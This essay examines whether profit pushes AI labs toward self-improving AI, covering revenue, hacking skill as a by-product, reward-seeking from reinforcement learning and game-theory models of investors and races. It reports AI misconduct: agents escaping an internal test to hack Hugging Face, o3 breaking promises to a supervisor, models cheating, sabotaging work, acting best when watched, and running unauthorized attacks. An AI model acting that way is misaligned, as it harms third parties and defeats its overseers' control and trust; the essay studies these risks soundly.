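Companies may talk about self-improving AI mainly to impress investors, and the timing of Anthropic's essay is one reason to suspect this. On June 1, 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. It published the essay, *When AI builds itself*, three days later. Fortune noted that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause just as it prepared to go public, with a valuation of almost $1 trillion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* asked whether the essay was "marketing hype and bluster". Constellation Research's *My internal monologue reading Anthropic's big idea posts* called the company's big thinking "marketing gold".

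Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares answer a version of this objection in *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that executives' motives cannot settle whether AI is dangerous, because a danger is equally real whether or not anyone profits from talking about it. Researchers with nothing to sell, including Yudkowsky and Soares, were giving such warnings years before the AI labs existed. The labs also often play down the danger. In 2015, OpenAI's Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but in 2023 he left that threat out when he listed his concerns to Congress.

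This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the marketing proves AI is safe, but it does not show that the companies intend to automate their research. A company could be right about the danger and still exaggerate its plans.

Anthropic's prospectus is some evidence that the company intends to build AI that builds AI. Mowshowitz found only a brief mention of existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, though a document for prospective shareholders should feature danger prominently if danger were the sales pitch. Using AI to build AI was far more important to the business Anthropic described. Anthropic seems to be asking investors to pay for this automation while discussing the danger mainly with other readers.

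A company's spending is better evidence than its statements that it plans to build AI that builds AI, but only if the spending would make no sense without that plan. Chan and colleagues write that frontier companies are investing a larger share of US national income than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program combined. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's compute commitments at about $800 billion. Neither figure is strong evidence of a plan to build self-improving AI, because the same chips can be used to serve customers.

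The labs' use of their own agents is more revealing. By mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents had worked fewer hours in total than the people. OpenAI presumably expects this research to be worth more than any sales it gave up to do it.

Dina (2026), in *Recursive puts $410m, most of its raise, into one AWS deal*, reported in July that Recursive had also committed about two-thirds of the $650 million it raised to a single multi-year contract with Amazon's cloud business. Recursive called this the smallest such deal it would sign. A startup that only wanted to look ambitious could have spent much less, so the contract is strong evidence that Recursive means to do large-scale AI research, though the same chips could also train ordinary models.

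METR, an outside evaluation organization, found that the rate of progress in AI research at Anthropic had roughly doubled since October 2025, and attributed most of the acceleration to the company's own use of AI. In *Making sense of Recursive Self Improvement*, invertedpassion (2026) cautions that Anthropic would not let METR share important data, and that Anthropic benefits from appearing to accelerate before its share sale.

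Even if much of the talk about self-improving AI is marketing, it still supports the view that profit rewards building it. Companies would not advertise this goal to investors unless they thought investors would fund it. Once a company has raised money on such a promise, it has to show progress to raise more.

### Automation with people in charge

Another objection is that the labs want to automate research but are not pursuing an intelligence explosion. A company could use AI to do most of the work while people choose the direction and check the results. Anthropic's essay distinguishes this from full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors and people mostly oversee and verify the work. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to the version with people in charge. OpenAI likewise says that people still set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results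 to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system.

The objection is correct about the present. Chan and colleagues agree that automation has not yet made research productive enough to trigger an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close. It is harder to say whether a profit-seeking company would choose to stop at automation under human direction.

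As people do less of the work of building a model, a company gains more speed by automating what is left. This follows from Amdahl's law, computing's version of the weak-link argument. Suppose people do 10 percent of the work and AI does the rest instantly. The whole process can then be at most 10 times as fast as before. If AI also does half of the remaining human work, the limit doubles to 20 times.

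At Anthropic, Claude wrote so much code that human review became a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now checks proposed changes before they enter the codebase. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai.

A company would still want people to make the decisions where their judgment is better than AI's, because a bad research decision can waste a lot of compute. Anthropic compared the next steps its researchers chose in real research sessions with those Claude suggested. Where the researcher had taken a wrong turn, Mythos Preview's suggestion was better 64 percent of the time. Where the researcher had made a strong choice, the models' suggestions were better only about 20 percent of the time. Anthropic therefore has a commercial reason to leave important decisions to good researchers,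 but it would lose that reason if Claude's judgment became better than theirs.

After that, human control would depend on the companies' promises. OpenAI says its decision whether to pursue rapid self-improvement must depend on preserving human control and on informed democratic choices. It also promises to slow or stop work on systems it cannot adequately safeguard. It has acted on this promise once, after agents in an internal test got onto the internet without permission and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release.

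Other research continued, and later restrictions had a limited effect on total computing power. In the training work that OpenAI analyzed, new security rules in August helped cut the computing power for one class of models, Astra, by 59.2 percent in a week. Increased work on other models offset about 85 percent of that reduction. OpenAI's safeguards can therefore slow work on a particular model much more than they slow the company's research overall.

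Anthropic expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it, but it has not committed to stopping alone. At Recursive, Socher relies on people to define the rewards and environments in which the AI improves itself, and believes this gives the company enough control.

One of Socher's own examples shows how that control can fail even when people define the goal. An AI told to raise a company's customer satisfaction score might create a million bots to call the service line and give top ratings. If it were then told that the ratings must come from real customers, it might give away a $1,000 gift certificate on every call.

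None of these companies promises to avoid full recursive self-improvement. OpenAI admits it does not yet know how to get there safely. Fortune (2026) reported in September that some people hope automated research will produce a breakthrough in alignment, while many safety experts share Ord's doubt that alignment will keep pace. Chan and colleagues add that as people do less of the research, they may lose the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems.

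## The case that dangerous capability arises as a by-product

Companies could create dangerous AI abilities, or dangerously accelerate AI development, as a by-product of pursuing ordinary commercial goals. Sales of better programming tools could fund the automation of AI research. Making a model more useful in general could also make it skilled at hacking. Training that rewards good results could produce models that pursue the reward by other means. And many firms selling separate AI services could together accelerate AI development, even if none of them had a self-improving system.

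This possibility complicates both arguments described so far. Even if companies seeking profit focus on selling AI office workers, as Erdil and Barnett think they will, they could still develop dangerous capabilities in the process. And if AI that builds AI is profitable, a company could speed up recursive self-improvement even after promising not to pursue it.

### The coding market pays for research automation

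Programmers have been among the AI companies' best customers. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes, runs and corrects software, to the general public in May 2025. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's annualized revenue had reached $1 billion by that November and more than $2.5 billion by February 2026.

AI researchers want most of the improvements these customers pay for. A software company wants an agent that can work for hours without help, find its own mistakes and cope with a large codebase. A lab wants the same abilities in an agent that sets up training runs.

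Suppose a lab with 2,000 researchers can spend $300 million on a better coding agent and expects to earn an extra $400 million from it. The expected earnings alone justify the spending. If the agent also makes the lab's researchers 10 percent more productive, the lab gains the equivalent of 200 researchers at no extra cost, even if its managers do not care how fast research goes.

AI had helped with AI research before, but customers did not pay for it in this way. Ord lists a 2016 AI-designed algorithm for training neural networks and a more efficient method of multiplying matrices that AI found in 2022. Each required its own research project, whereas a coding agent helps with any project that involves programming.

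OpenAI and Anthropic openly want to automate their research, but even if they gave up that ambition, their research would speed up as a by-product of selling coding agents. Customers would still pay for better agents, and the companies' own engineers would still use them. To avoid this, a lab would have to keep its staff from using its own product or make the product worse at machine learning than at other programming, and either choice would cost money.

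There is more reason to doubt how far the coding market can take research automation. Customers may come to care most about low prices, reliability and how well an agent works with their existing software. AI research also depends on choosing which experiments to run and interpreting unclear results, and a company that wants a new payments page has little use for those skills. Anthropic's models still rarely improve on a good researcher's choice of next step. The coding market could therefore pay for automating the engineering in AI research and leave the judgment to people, unless customers in fields such as drug development want to buy research judgment as well. A lab that wanted to automate that judgment too might have to do so deliberately.

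### Hacking skill comes with coding skill

An engineer repairing a program has to notice where it does something its author did not intend, and a hacker looks for the same thing. A company that trains a model to fix software may therefore also get a model that can break into it.

Anthropic says that Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it announced in April 2026, learned to hack without being explicitly trained to do so. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes this skill as "a downstream consequence" of the model's general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently. That progress made it better at both repairing and exploiting software flaws.

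The skill appeared quickly. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that its Claude Opus 4.6 model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Carlini and colleagues tested Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview on flaws in the Firefox browser that its developers had already fixed in a newer version. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit, a program that uses a flaw to attack a system, only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181. Mythos Preview also found previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and had a working exploit the next morning.

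Anthropic then gave access to the model only to a handpicked group of technology and cybersecurity companies, and OpenAI was preparing a similarly limited release of a comparable model, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). This somewhat supports the view that firms respond to danger even when it costs them sales. But Anthropic had already built the model by then, so it could only decide whom to sell it to.

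AI models have continued to get better at hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute says that two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely complete tasks meant for beginners. The institute also estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks that AI can complete with 80 percent reliability, measured by how long they take human experts. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in November 2025 the institute estimated this length was doubling every eight months, and that by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. Over a year, the length would grow almost threefold at the earlier rate and almost sixfold at the revised one.

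In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the AI Security Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The institute then built harder simulations with the British government's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every completed run. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of compute.

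The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, which a member of the public using the ordinary product would have to get past. No security team was watching the network, and an error in the setup gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Even so, the National Cyber Security Centre responded that organizations must reassess their resilience now (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*).

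*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the evaluator Irregular, compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol on finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Astra's success rate was 63 percent on easy challenges and 39 percent on hard ones, compared with 14 and 17 percent for Sol. Neither model solved any "elite" challenges.

Mathematical skill may have brought a similar danger. Much of the cryptography that protects the internet relies on mathematical problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly, so a better mathematician may be a better codebreaker. In a joint statement on December 5, 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of this cryptography while testing unreleased models. They told the US government first and have not named the algorithms or revealed their methods. They see no immediate threat to the public and say that newer US standards, designed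 to resist quantum computers, are unaffected. Both companies could have found weaknesses because codebreaking comes with general mathematical ability, or because they both asked their models to look for them.

The same doubt applies to hacking, because AI companies test for it deliberately. A month after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic published *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Socher of Recursive told Fortune that an AI asked to hack "will get better and better at hacking". Lichtenberg also reports Socher's complaint that some labs spend tens of millions of dollars running agents on ExploitBench, a test of how far AI can get in exploiting real software flaws. Socher competes with these labs and did not name any.

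Testing a skill is different from training it, but companies often start trying to improve what they measure closely. Outsiders also cannot check Anthropic's account of how it trained Mythos Preview. Anthropic says it did not "explicitly" train the model to hack, but some of the coding exercises may have involved security. The claim also covers only that model. Now that customers want AI to find flaws in their software, labs have a good commercial reason to train models to do so.

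If they do, the skill is intended, even though the harm is not. A lab that sells flaw-finding to banks does not want criminals to rob them, but it has built something that criminals could use. The strongest version of the by-product claim, that hacking ability appears without anyone seeking it, rests mainly on Anthropic's word about one model. There is much better support for the weaker claim that companies cannot easily sell AI that is excellent at securing software without also creating AI that is excellent at attacking it.

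Defenders can use the same AI. Carlini and colleagues expect them to benefit more than attackers in the long run, as they did from earlier tools that search for bugs automatically, but warn that attackers could have the advantage first. When they wrote, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1 percent of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found.

Testing a model's capabilities can itself be dangerous. According to *Whoever Defines the Reward Defines the Intelligence* (Brinsa, 2026), OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 began as an evaluation of its models' hacking ability.

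### Training for reward can teach models to seek it

Labs give models many of their most valuable skills through reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores each attempt at a task and training makes whatever led to a high score more likely. A model could learn to do the task well, or it could learn to work out what the grader checks and satisfy that. Researchers call the second reward-seeking, and it is hard to detect because both kinds of model behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developer wants.

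*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to tell them apart. The researchers, from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research, changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behavior changed too. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 model from four points in a single reinforcement learning run that aimed at capability and included no safety training.

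The researchers further trained two copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and academic papers. One copy's documents said that the grader preferred one style of code and that users preferred another. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did ordinary coding tasks. The styles were equally good, so the choice between them showed whether the model was following the grader's preference or the users'.

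The researchers needed the conflict between grader and users because a model that learned only about the grader might reasonably assume that users wanted the same thing. If *R* is the share of answers written in a given style, the basic measure is

*R*(grader wants the style, users don't) − *R*(users want it, grader doesn't).

A model scores about zero if it ignores both preferences, below zero if it follows users, and above zero if it follows the grader. For example, if a model uses the style in 80 percent of answers when the grader prefers it and 30 percent when users prefer it, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favor. For most comparisons, the researchers converted the shares to log-odds so that a style the model almost always or almost never used could still show an effect.

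On average across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided with the grader more than earlier ones did, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or European law. When the documents set those three against one another, the results changed much less during training, so o3 had not simply become more responsive to anybody's wishes. The increase was clear on two of the four main tests, but results on the other two were mixed.

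The researchers also tested the model's honesty. The model first had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it could finish its coding task only by using that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

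The gap grew from 16 points to 78. A test in which the model could falsify reports showed a similar pattern. The late version had broken its promise about as often before it read the documents, so it was already acting as if the grader rewarded only finished tasks. These results come from fairly short tasks and one training run, without the safety training that a company would normally add.

Commercial training may favor this habit of guessing what the grader wants, because a company that wants to sell one model for many jobs has good reason to train it on many kinds of task. Suppose a lab runs 1,000 rounds of training. If every round uses the same kind of task, a trick that works only on that task has 1,000 chances to earn a reward, and so does the general habit. If the lab spreads the rounds evenly over 100 kinds of task, each special trick has only 10 chances, while the general habit still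 has 1,000.

Two mathematical models support this reasoning. *Physics of RL* describes the simpler one, in which sufficiently varied training makes reward-seeking prevail even if it is very rare at the start, though the rarer it is, the more varied the training must be. In *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety organization Redwood Research present a framework that separates the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning. They tested it on several training setups. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across many tasks, including reward-seeking.

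In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the o3 experiment on Olmo 3, whose developers publish versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This is evidence against treating reward-seeking as an inevitable result of the training, but it is hard to say how strong. Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents and training recipe many times to get reliable results, and they warn that finding no effect on a new model could mean that the method had not worked. Olmo 3 and o3 also went through different training. The two experiments suggest that reinforcement learning can produce reward-seeking, and that nobody yet knows how much reinforcement learning, or what kind, is enough.

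Researchers can observe AI systems cheating more easily than they can determine why. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says current systems routinely write code that passes only the known tests, or play down problems in their work, though not fully coherently. In *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, researchers put loopholes in four training games, and the models often learned to exploit them without being told to.

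In December 2026, the security startup Gray Swan began publishing cheating rates in its Frontier Hazard Tracker. Across 25 scenarios, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 percent of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1 percent, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0 percent of runs and its Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 percent.

Such large differences, even between two models from one company, suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. They have a commercial reason to do so, because customers don't want to pay for software that only appears to work. Reinforcement learning can also help. OpenAI researchers found that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic situations improved a model's behavior on many other tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open-weight model but found a much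 weaker effect on the others they tried.

But customers can punish only the cheating they notice, and a reward-seeking model would behave best when it expected someone to check. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model could therefore do very well on tests of its behavior. A low cheating rate is thus stronger evidence of good behavior in the situations a test covers than in others. In September 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra, a close relative of the model with the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tracker, carried out unauthorized attacks on software suppliers in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had.

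Researchers also disagree about whether a model that learns to cheat starts to misbehave in other ways. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* lists studies with mixed results. In one, Anthropic researchers trained a model on flawed coding tasks from the company's real training program, and it then sabotaged work and cooperated with malicious users. They could prevent this by stopping the cheating, adding varied safety training, or changing how the instructions described the cheating.

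Reward-seeking becomes more dangerous as a model's other abilities grow. A weak reward-seeking model may hand in bad code to get a high score, while one that can take over a company network has more ways to get that score, some of which harm people outside the lab. Labs also plan to use AI for safety research, where a reward-seeking model could produce convincing evidence that its successor is safe even if it isn't.

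### Many services can accelerate together

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a 2019 report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, the engineer Eric Drexler described how AI progress could accelerate without any single company or AI system being the source.

Drexler analyzes AI in terms of the tasks it performs for people, such as translating a document or designing a circuit, which he calls services. He thought that researchers had relied too much on the image of an advanced AI as a mind with goals of its own. As developers automate more tasks, the services expand to cover nearly everything people want done, including the development of new services. Drexler calls this comprehensive AI services. Together, the services could do anything that a superintelligent machine could, but no single service would need goals beyond its own task.

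AI research is made up of tasks too, so services can automate it. One service might prepare data, another propose designs and a third test the results, and the resulting better AI would improve all three. This recursive improvement would take place across a whole technology rather than inside one machine that rewrites itself. People would still decide what to build. They could order an AI agent that acts independently, but progress would not depend on such agents. Drexler expected self-modifying agents to become less useful as they became easier to build, because ordinary services would already provide the same abilities.

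Drexler's account is reassuring about some dangers. A translation service can encode a great deal of knowledge about the world without planning how to change it. If separate systems do separate parts of the research, a system with the wrong aims has less chance to corrupt all its successors, and people can inspect the work as it passes between systems.

Drexler's account is much less reassuring about speed. Suppose a chip designer, a cloud company and an AI lab each use AI services to become 26 percent more efficient in a year. If their gains multiply, a dollar buys twice as much AI capability at the end of the year, without a remarkable gain at any one firm. Faster progress then improves the services that all three use. Ord's concern that AI capability could outrun safety research and society's ability to respond applies whether the acceleration happens in one lab or a thousand firms. Misuse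 also remains possible. A service that finds software flaws on request is the kind of bounded tool Drexler describes, and he recognized that services this capable would bring their own risks.

The industry also has not developed quite as Drexler's account would suggest. Frontier labs sell general-purpose models, and customers like to hand over a whole job rather than assemble a dozen narrow services. The reassuring parts of the account apply less to these models as they work more independently.

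Acceleration spread across many firms would also probably be slower than acceleration inside one lab. Firms keep secrets from one another, negotiate contracts and wait for their suppliers' next release, while a lab that does everything itself can use an improvement immediately. This is a good reason to expect any very sudden jump in capability to come from a single lab, but acceleration spread across many firms would be harder to stop. A lab that became alarmed by its own research could pause it. If the acceleration came from thousands of ordinary purchases, a firm that dropped out would mostly just lose its customers to a competitor, and a law against self-improving AI systems might not apply to any of those purchases.

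## Whether investors and rival firms would accept the risk

A company needs money to attempt an intelligence explosion. Economists and AI researchers have built formal models in which self-interested investors provide that money, even though the project could destroy everything they own. They have also built models in which self-interested rival companies race toward a disaster that would ruin them all.

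### How danger can make a share more attractive

Miller's 2012 model concerns a firm that is trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. The attempt can end in three ways:

- **Unsuccessful:** The firm fails to build AGI, and its investors lose money.
- **Riches:** The firm builds AGI, its investors become enormously wealthy, and money keeps its value.
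- **Foom:** The AGI sets off an intelligence explosion that makes money worthless, perhaps by killing everyone, by ending scarcity or by creating a world too strange for money.

Miller told MIRI that investing in such a firm can be like betting that a huge asteroid will miss the Earth. A bettor should be willing to stake everything, because losing the bet makes no difference if the asteroid hits.

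Suppose a firm has a 5 percent chance of paying investors 15 times their stake and otherwise pays nothing. It returns an average of $0.75 per dollar, so investors do better with a fund that returns $1. The firm then adopts a more dangerous research plan. The chance of Riches is still 5 percent, but the chance of Foom is now 80 percent, leaving a 15 percent chance of other failures. Money is worth nothing in a Foom wherever it was invested, so only the other 20 percent of cases matter to the choice. The firm pays $15 per dollar in a quarter of those cases, an average of $3.75 compared with $1 from the fund, so the extra danger makes its shares a much better investment.

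More generally, if *p* is the chance of Riches, *R* the payoff per dollar and *f* the chance of Foom, an investor should compare the fund's return with *pR*/(1 − *f*). In this example *pR* is 0.75, so the firm beats the fund once the chance of Foom passes 25 percent. If the chance of Foom is only 1 percent, the firm's return rises from $0.75 to about $0.76, which would change almost no investor's mind. Miller conceded in the interview that the analysis becomes worthless if an explosion is unlikely enough. Hanson objected to Miller's assumptions but accepted the logic.

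The model applies even if investors never think about Foom. An investor who judges the firm only by what happens if the world carries on as usual will make the same choice. As Hanson put it, the share price estimates the firm's returns in outcomes where money still has value, while society cares about all outcomes.

The model also assumes that a Foom wipes out every investment equally. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* disputes the common claim that money won't matter once AGI exists. If property survives and the firm's owners keep their shares, an explosion might make them richer, which is another reason to invest. If other property survives but the firm's shares become worthless, perhaps because a government seizes the company, the explosion counts as an ordinary loss. If that happens in half of the Foom cases above, the firm's return falls from $3.75 to $1.25, which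 still beats the fund.

Miller also reached the strange conclusion that a firm might deliberately make its software incompatible with methods for building friendly AGI, to attract investors. If a firm that has built AGI could choose between Riches and an explosion that creates a utopia for everyone, it could not credibly promise to choose Riches, because its own investors would prefer the utopia. But small investors would have no financial reason to buy shares, because they would enjoy the utopia either way. If the only explosion the firm could cause would kill everyone, its promise to choose Riches is believable. Miller allowed an exception where methods for building friendly AGI also make commercial success more likely. That exception seems more relevant to today's labs, because customers also want AI that does what they intend.

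### When one investor's money changes the risk

In the MIRI interview, Muehlhauser objected that nobody can stop an asteroid, but investors can refuse to fund a dangerous project and encourage others to refuse too. Miller replied by describing a mine that probably contains mithril, a precious metal from Tolkien's fiction, but where digging might wake a Balrog, a monster that would destroy civilization. The mine's promoter tells a worried investor that the project doesn't need any one backer, because other people will fund it, including some who don't believe in Balrogs. The promoter adds that even if this mine never opens, somebody else will eventually dig there, perhaps a government that wants mithril for its army, so the investor faces the danger either way and might as well share the profits.

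The argument depends on the premise that one investor's money does not change the risk. Suppose the firm in the earlier example needs $1 billion, and each dollar withheld reduces the 80 percent chance of Foom proportionally. Counting all outcomes, someone with $10,000 can expect $7,500 from the firm or $2,000 from the fund, so investing in the firm is worth $5,500 more. Refusing would lower the chance of Foom by 0.0008 percentage points. Even if this person would pay $10 million to avoid a Foom that was otherwise certain, that reduction is worth only $80 to them.

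The premise is false for an investor who would supply $100 million, a tenth of what the firm needs. Investing is now worth $55 million more than the fund, but refusing would lower the chance of Foom by 8 percentage points. That reduction is worth $800 million to someone with a $10 billion fortune to lose. This investor should refuse unless there is at least a 93 percent chance that someone else would supply the money.

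People who buy a few Anthropic shares on the stock market will be small investors in this sense. The company's co-founders, who hold a majority of the ordinary votes, and the venture capital firms that led Recursive's funding round are not small investors. Their choices could change the risk, so Miller's argument gives them much less of an excuse.

Investors could also stop a startup with no sales by agreeing not to fund it, because it needs outside money. But each investor would be tempted to break the agreement and buy in cheaply while the others stayed out. Google would be even harder to stop this way because it has other income.

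### The race between developers

Even a company with cautious investors may take risks to beat its rivals. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled a race to build the first AI powerful enough to transform the world:

1. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety.
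3. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down.
4. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

A team's payoff is 1 if it wins and its AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If another team succeeds, the payoff is 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, where no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

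The calculation is simplest when the teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, so they all choose the same safety level *s*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the cut also raises the chance of disaster by *ε* in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and loss balance when *se*/*μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that number is above 1. With five teams, *e* = 1 and *μ* = 2, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent.

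The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to other cases, with *μ* kept at 2.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity between them make a disaster more likely. Surprisingly, so does more knowledge. When all teams know one another's capability, the most capable team always wins. If it leads the runner-up by *Δ*, it chooses a safety level of *s* = *Δ*/*e*, where *e* is the level of enmity, because if it were any more careful, the runner-up would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. At full enmity, a leader who is 0.2 ahead accepts an 80 percent chance of disaster. Closer races are therefore more dangerous, and the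 leading labs' test scores have been close.

These results have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking, extra teams can make the race safer. With *e* = 0.5 and *μ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 percent to 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When capability matters little and enmity is low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

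Whether firms would accept the risk also depends on who would suffer from a disaster. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in the 2013 model a disaster gives every firm a payoff of zero, so a careful team loses as much as the careless team that beat it. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, the risk falls only on developers who ignore safety procedures. A developer's own caution therefore protects it, whereas in the 2013 model caution protects a team only if that team wins.

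### Rivals who can respond to each other

Later models qualify the finding that knowledge is dangerous. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) studies countries racing to use a dangerous military technology. It finds that countries compete less when they learn that the gap between them is wide, and more when they learn that it is narrow. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead makes victory much more likely. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, a country that is behind does not use a risky technology until it catches up, provided that the rivals are only moderately hostile or that the trailing country is not very capable.

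Companies can also watch each other and change speed, unlike the teams in the 2013 model. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximizing firms that can do this. In this model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, slower than the firms can advance capability. Whenever the leading firm's capability gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Each firm's profit rises with its own capability and falls with its rival's.

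Suppose that if both firms race, their profits grow by 8 percent a year, and that if both slow to the speed of safety, half their top speed, profits grow by 4 percent. Suppose also that a firm racing against a rival that stood still would see its profits grow by 20 percent a year. If the risk is constant whenever capability is ahead of safety, Fudenberg and Koh's formulas give three results:

- Below a risk of 4 percent a year, the firms cannot sustain a joint slowdown, because either would gain by racing.
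- Between 4 and 10 percent, they may both race or both hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.
- Above 10 percent, they can hold back together, and an all-out race is no longer an equilibrium, because the leader would gain by slowing down for a while even if its rival did not.

Two firms that cared only about profit would race despite a risk of just under 4 percent a year, which adds up to about one chance in three over a decade.

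In the middle range, both firms would be better off if both held back, but neither can bring that about alone. The heads of the AI companies have talked as if they were in this position. According to Fudenberg and Koh, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called in September 2026 for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support. But a company can easily voice support without acting on it, so these statements are weak evidence that any of them would slow down.

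In Fudenberg and Koh's model, restraint is easier when firms know about each other's progress, because they can catch a rival that speeds up. If firms saw each other's AI models only six months after development, a firm that secretly doubled its speed could gain the equivalent of three months of full-speed work before its rival noticed. In the middle range, a long enough delay can make a joint slowdown impossible to sustain. The teams in the 2013 model choose their level of safety only once, so the leader mainly uses knowledge of its rivals to judge how little care it can take. Fudenberg and Koh's model is closer to the AI industry, where companies adjust their plans all the time, but it has only two firms and assumes that both know exactly how far safety has advanced.

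*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) examines how much competition speeds up labs. A catastrophe would destroy what every lab owns, but each lab counts only its own loss. Each also wants to arrive early to improve its chance of winning the market, but the labs gain nothing from this as a group because one of them will win it anyway.

In Gan's main example, three labs go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. If they adopt the common pace that is best for them jointly, it takes 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. The outcomes differ because a racing lab demands a larger gain in safety in return for delay. Suppose the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 50 percent. A racing lab would accept another month's delay only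 if it raised that chance to about 54 percent, while labs acting together would accept the delay if it raised the chance to 50.1 percent.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs would race at that speed, so these numbers are not forecasts. If the chance of catastrophe starts at 25 percent instead, the common pace lowers it to about 4 percent. Gan also leaves out the money labs earn from customers along the way, which could give them a reason to use fewer chips for research.

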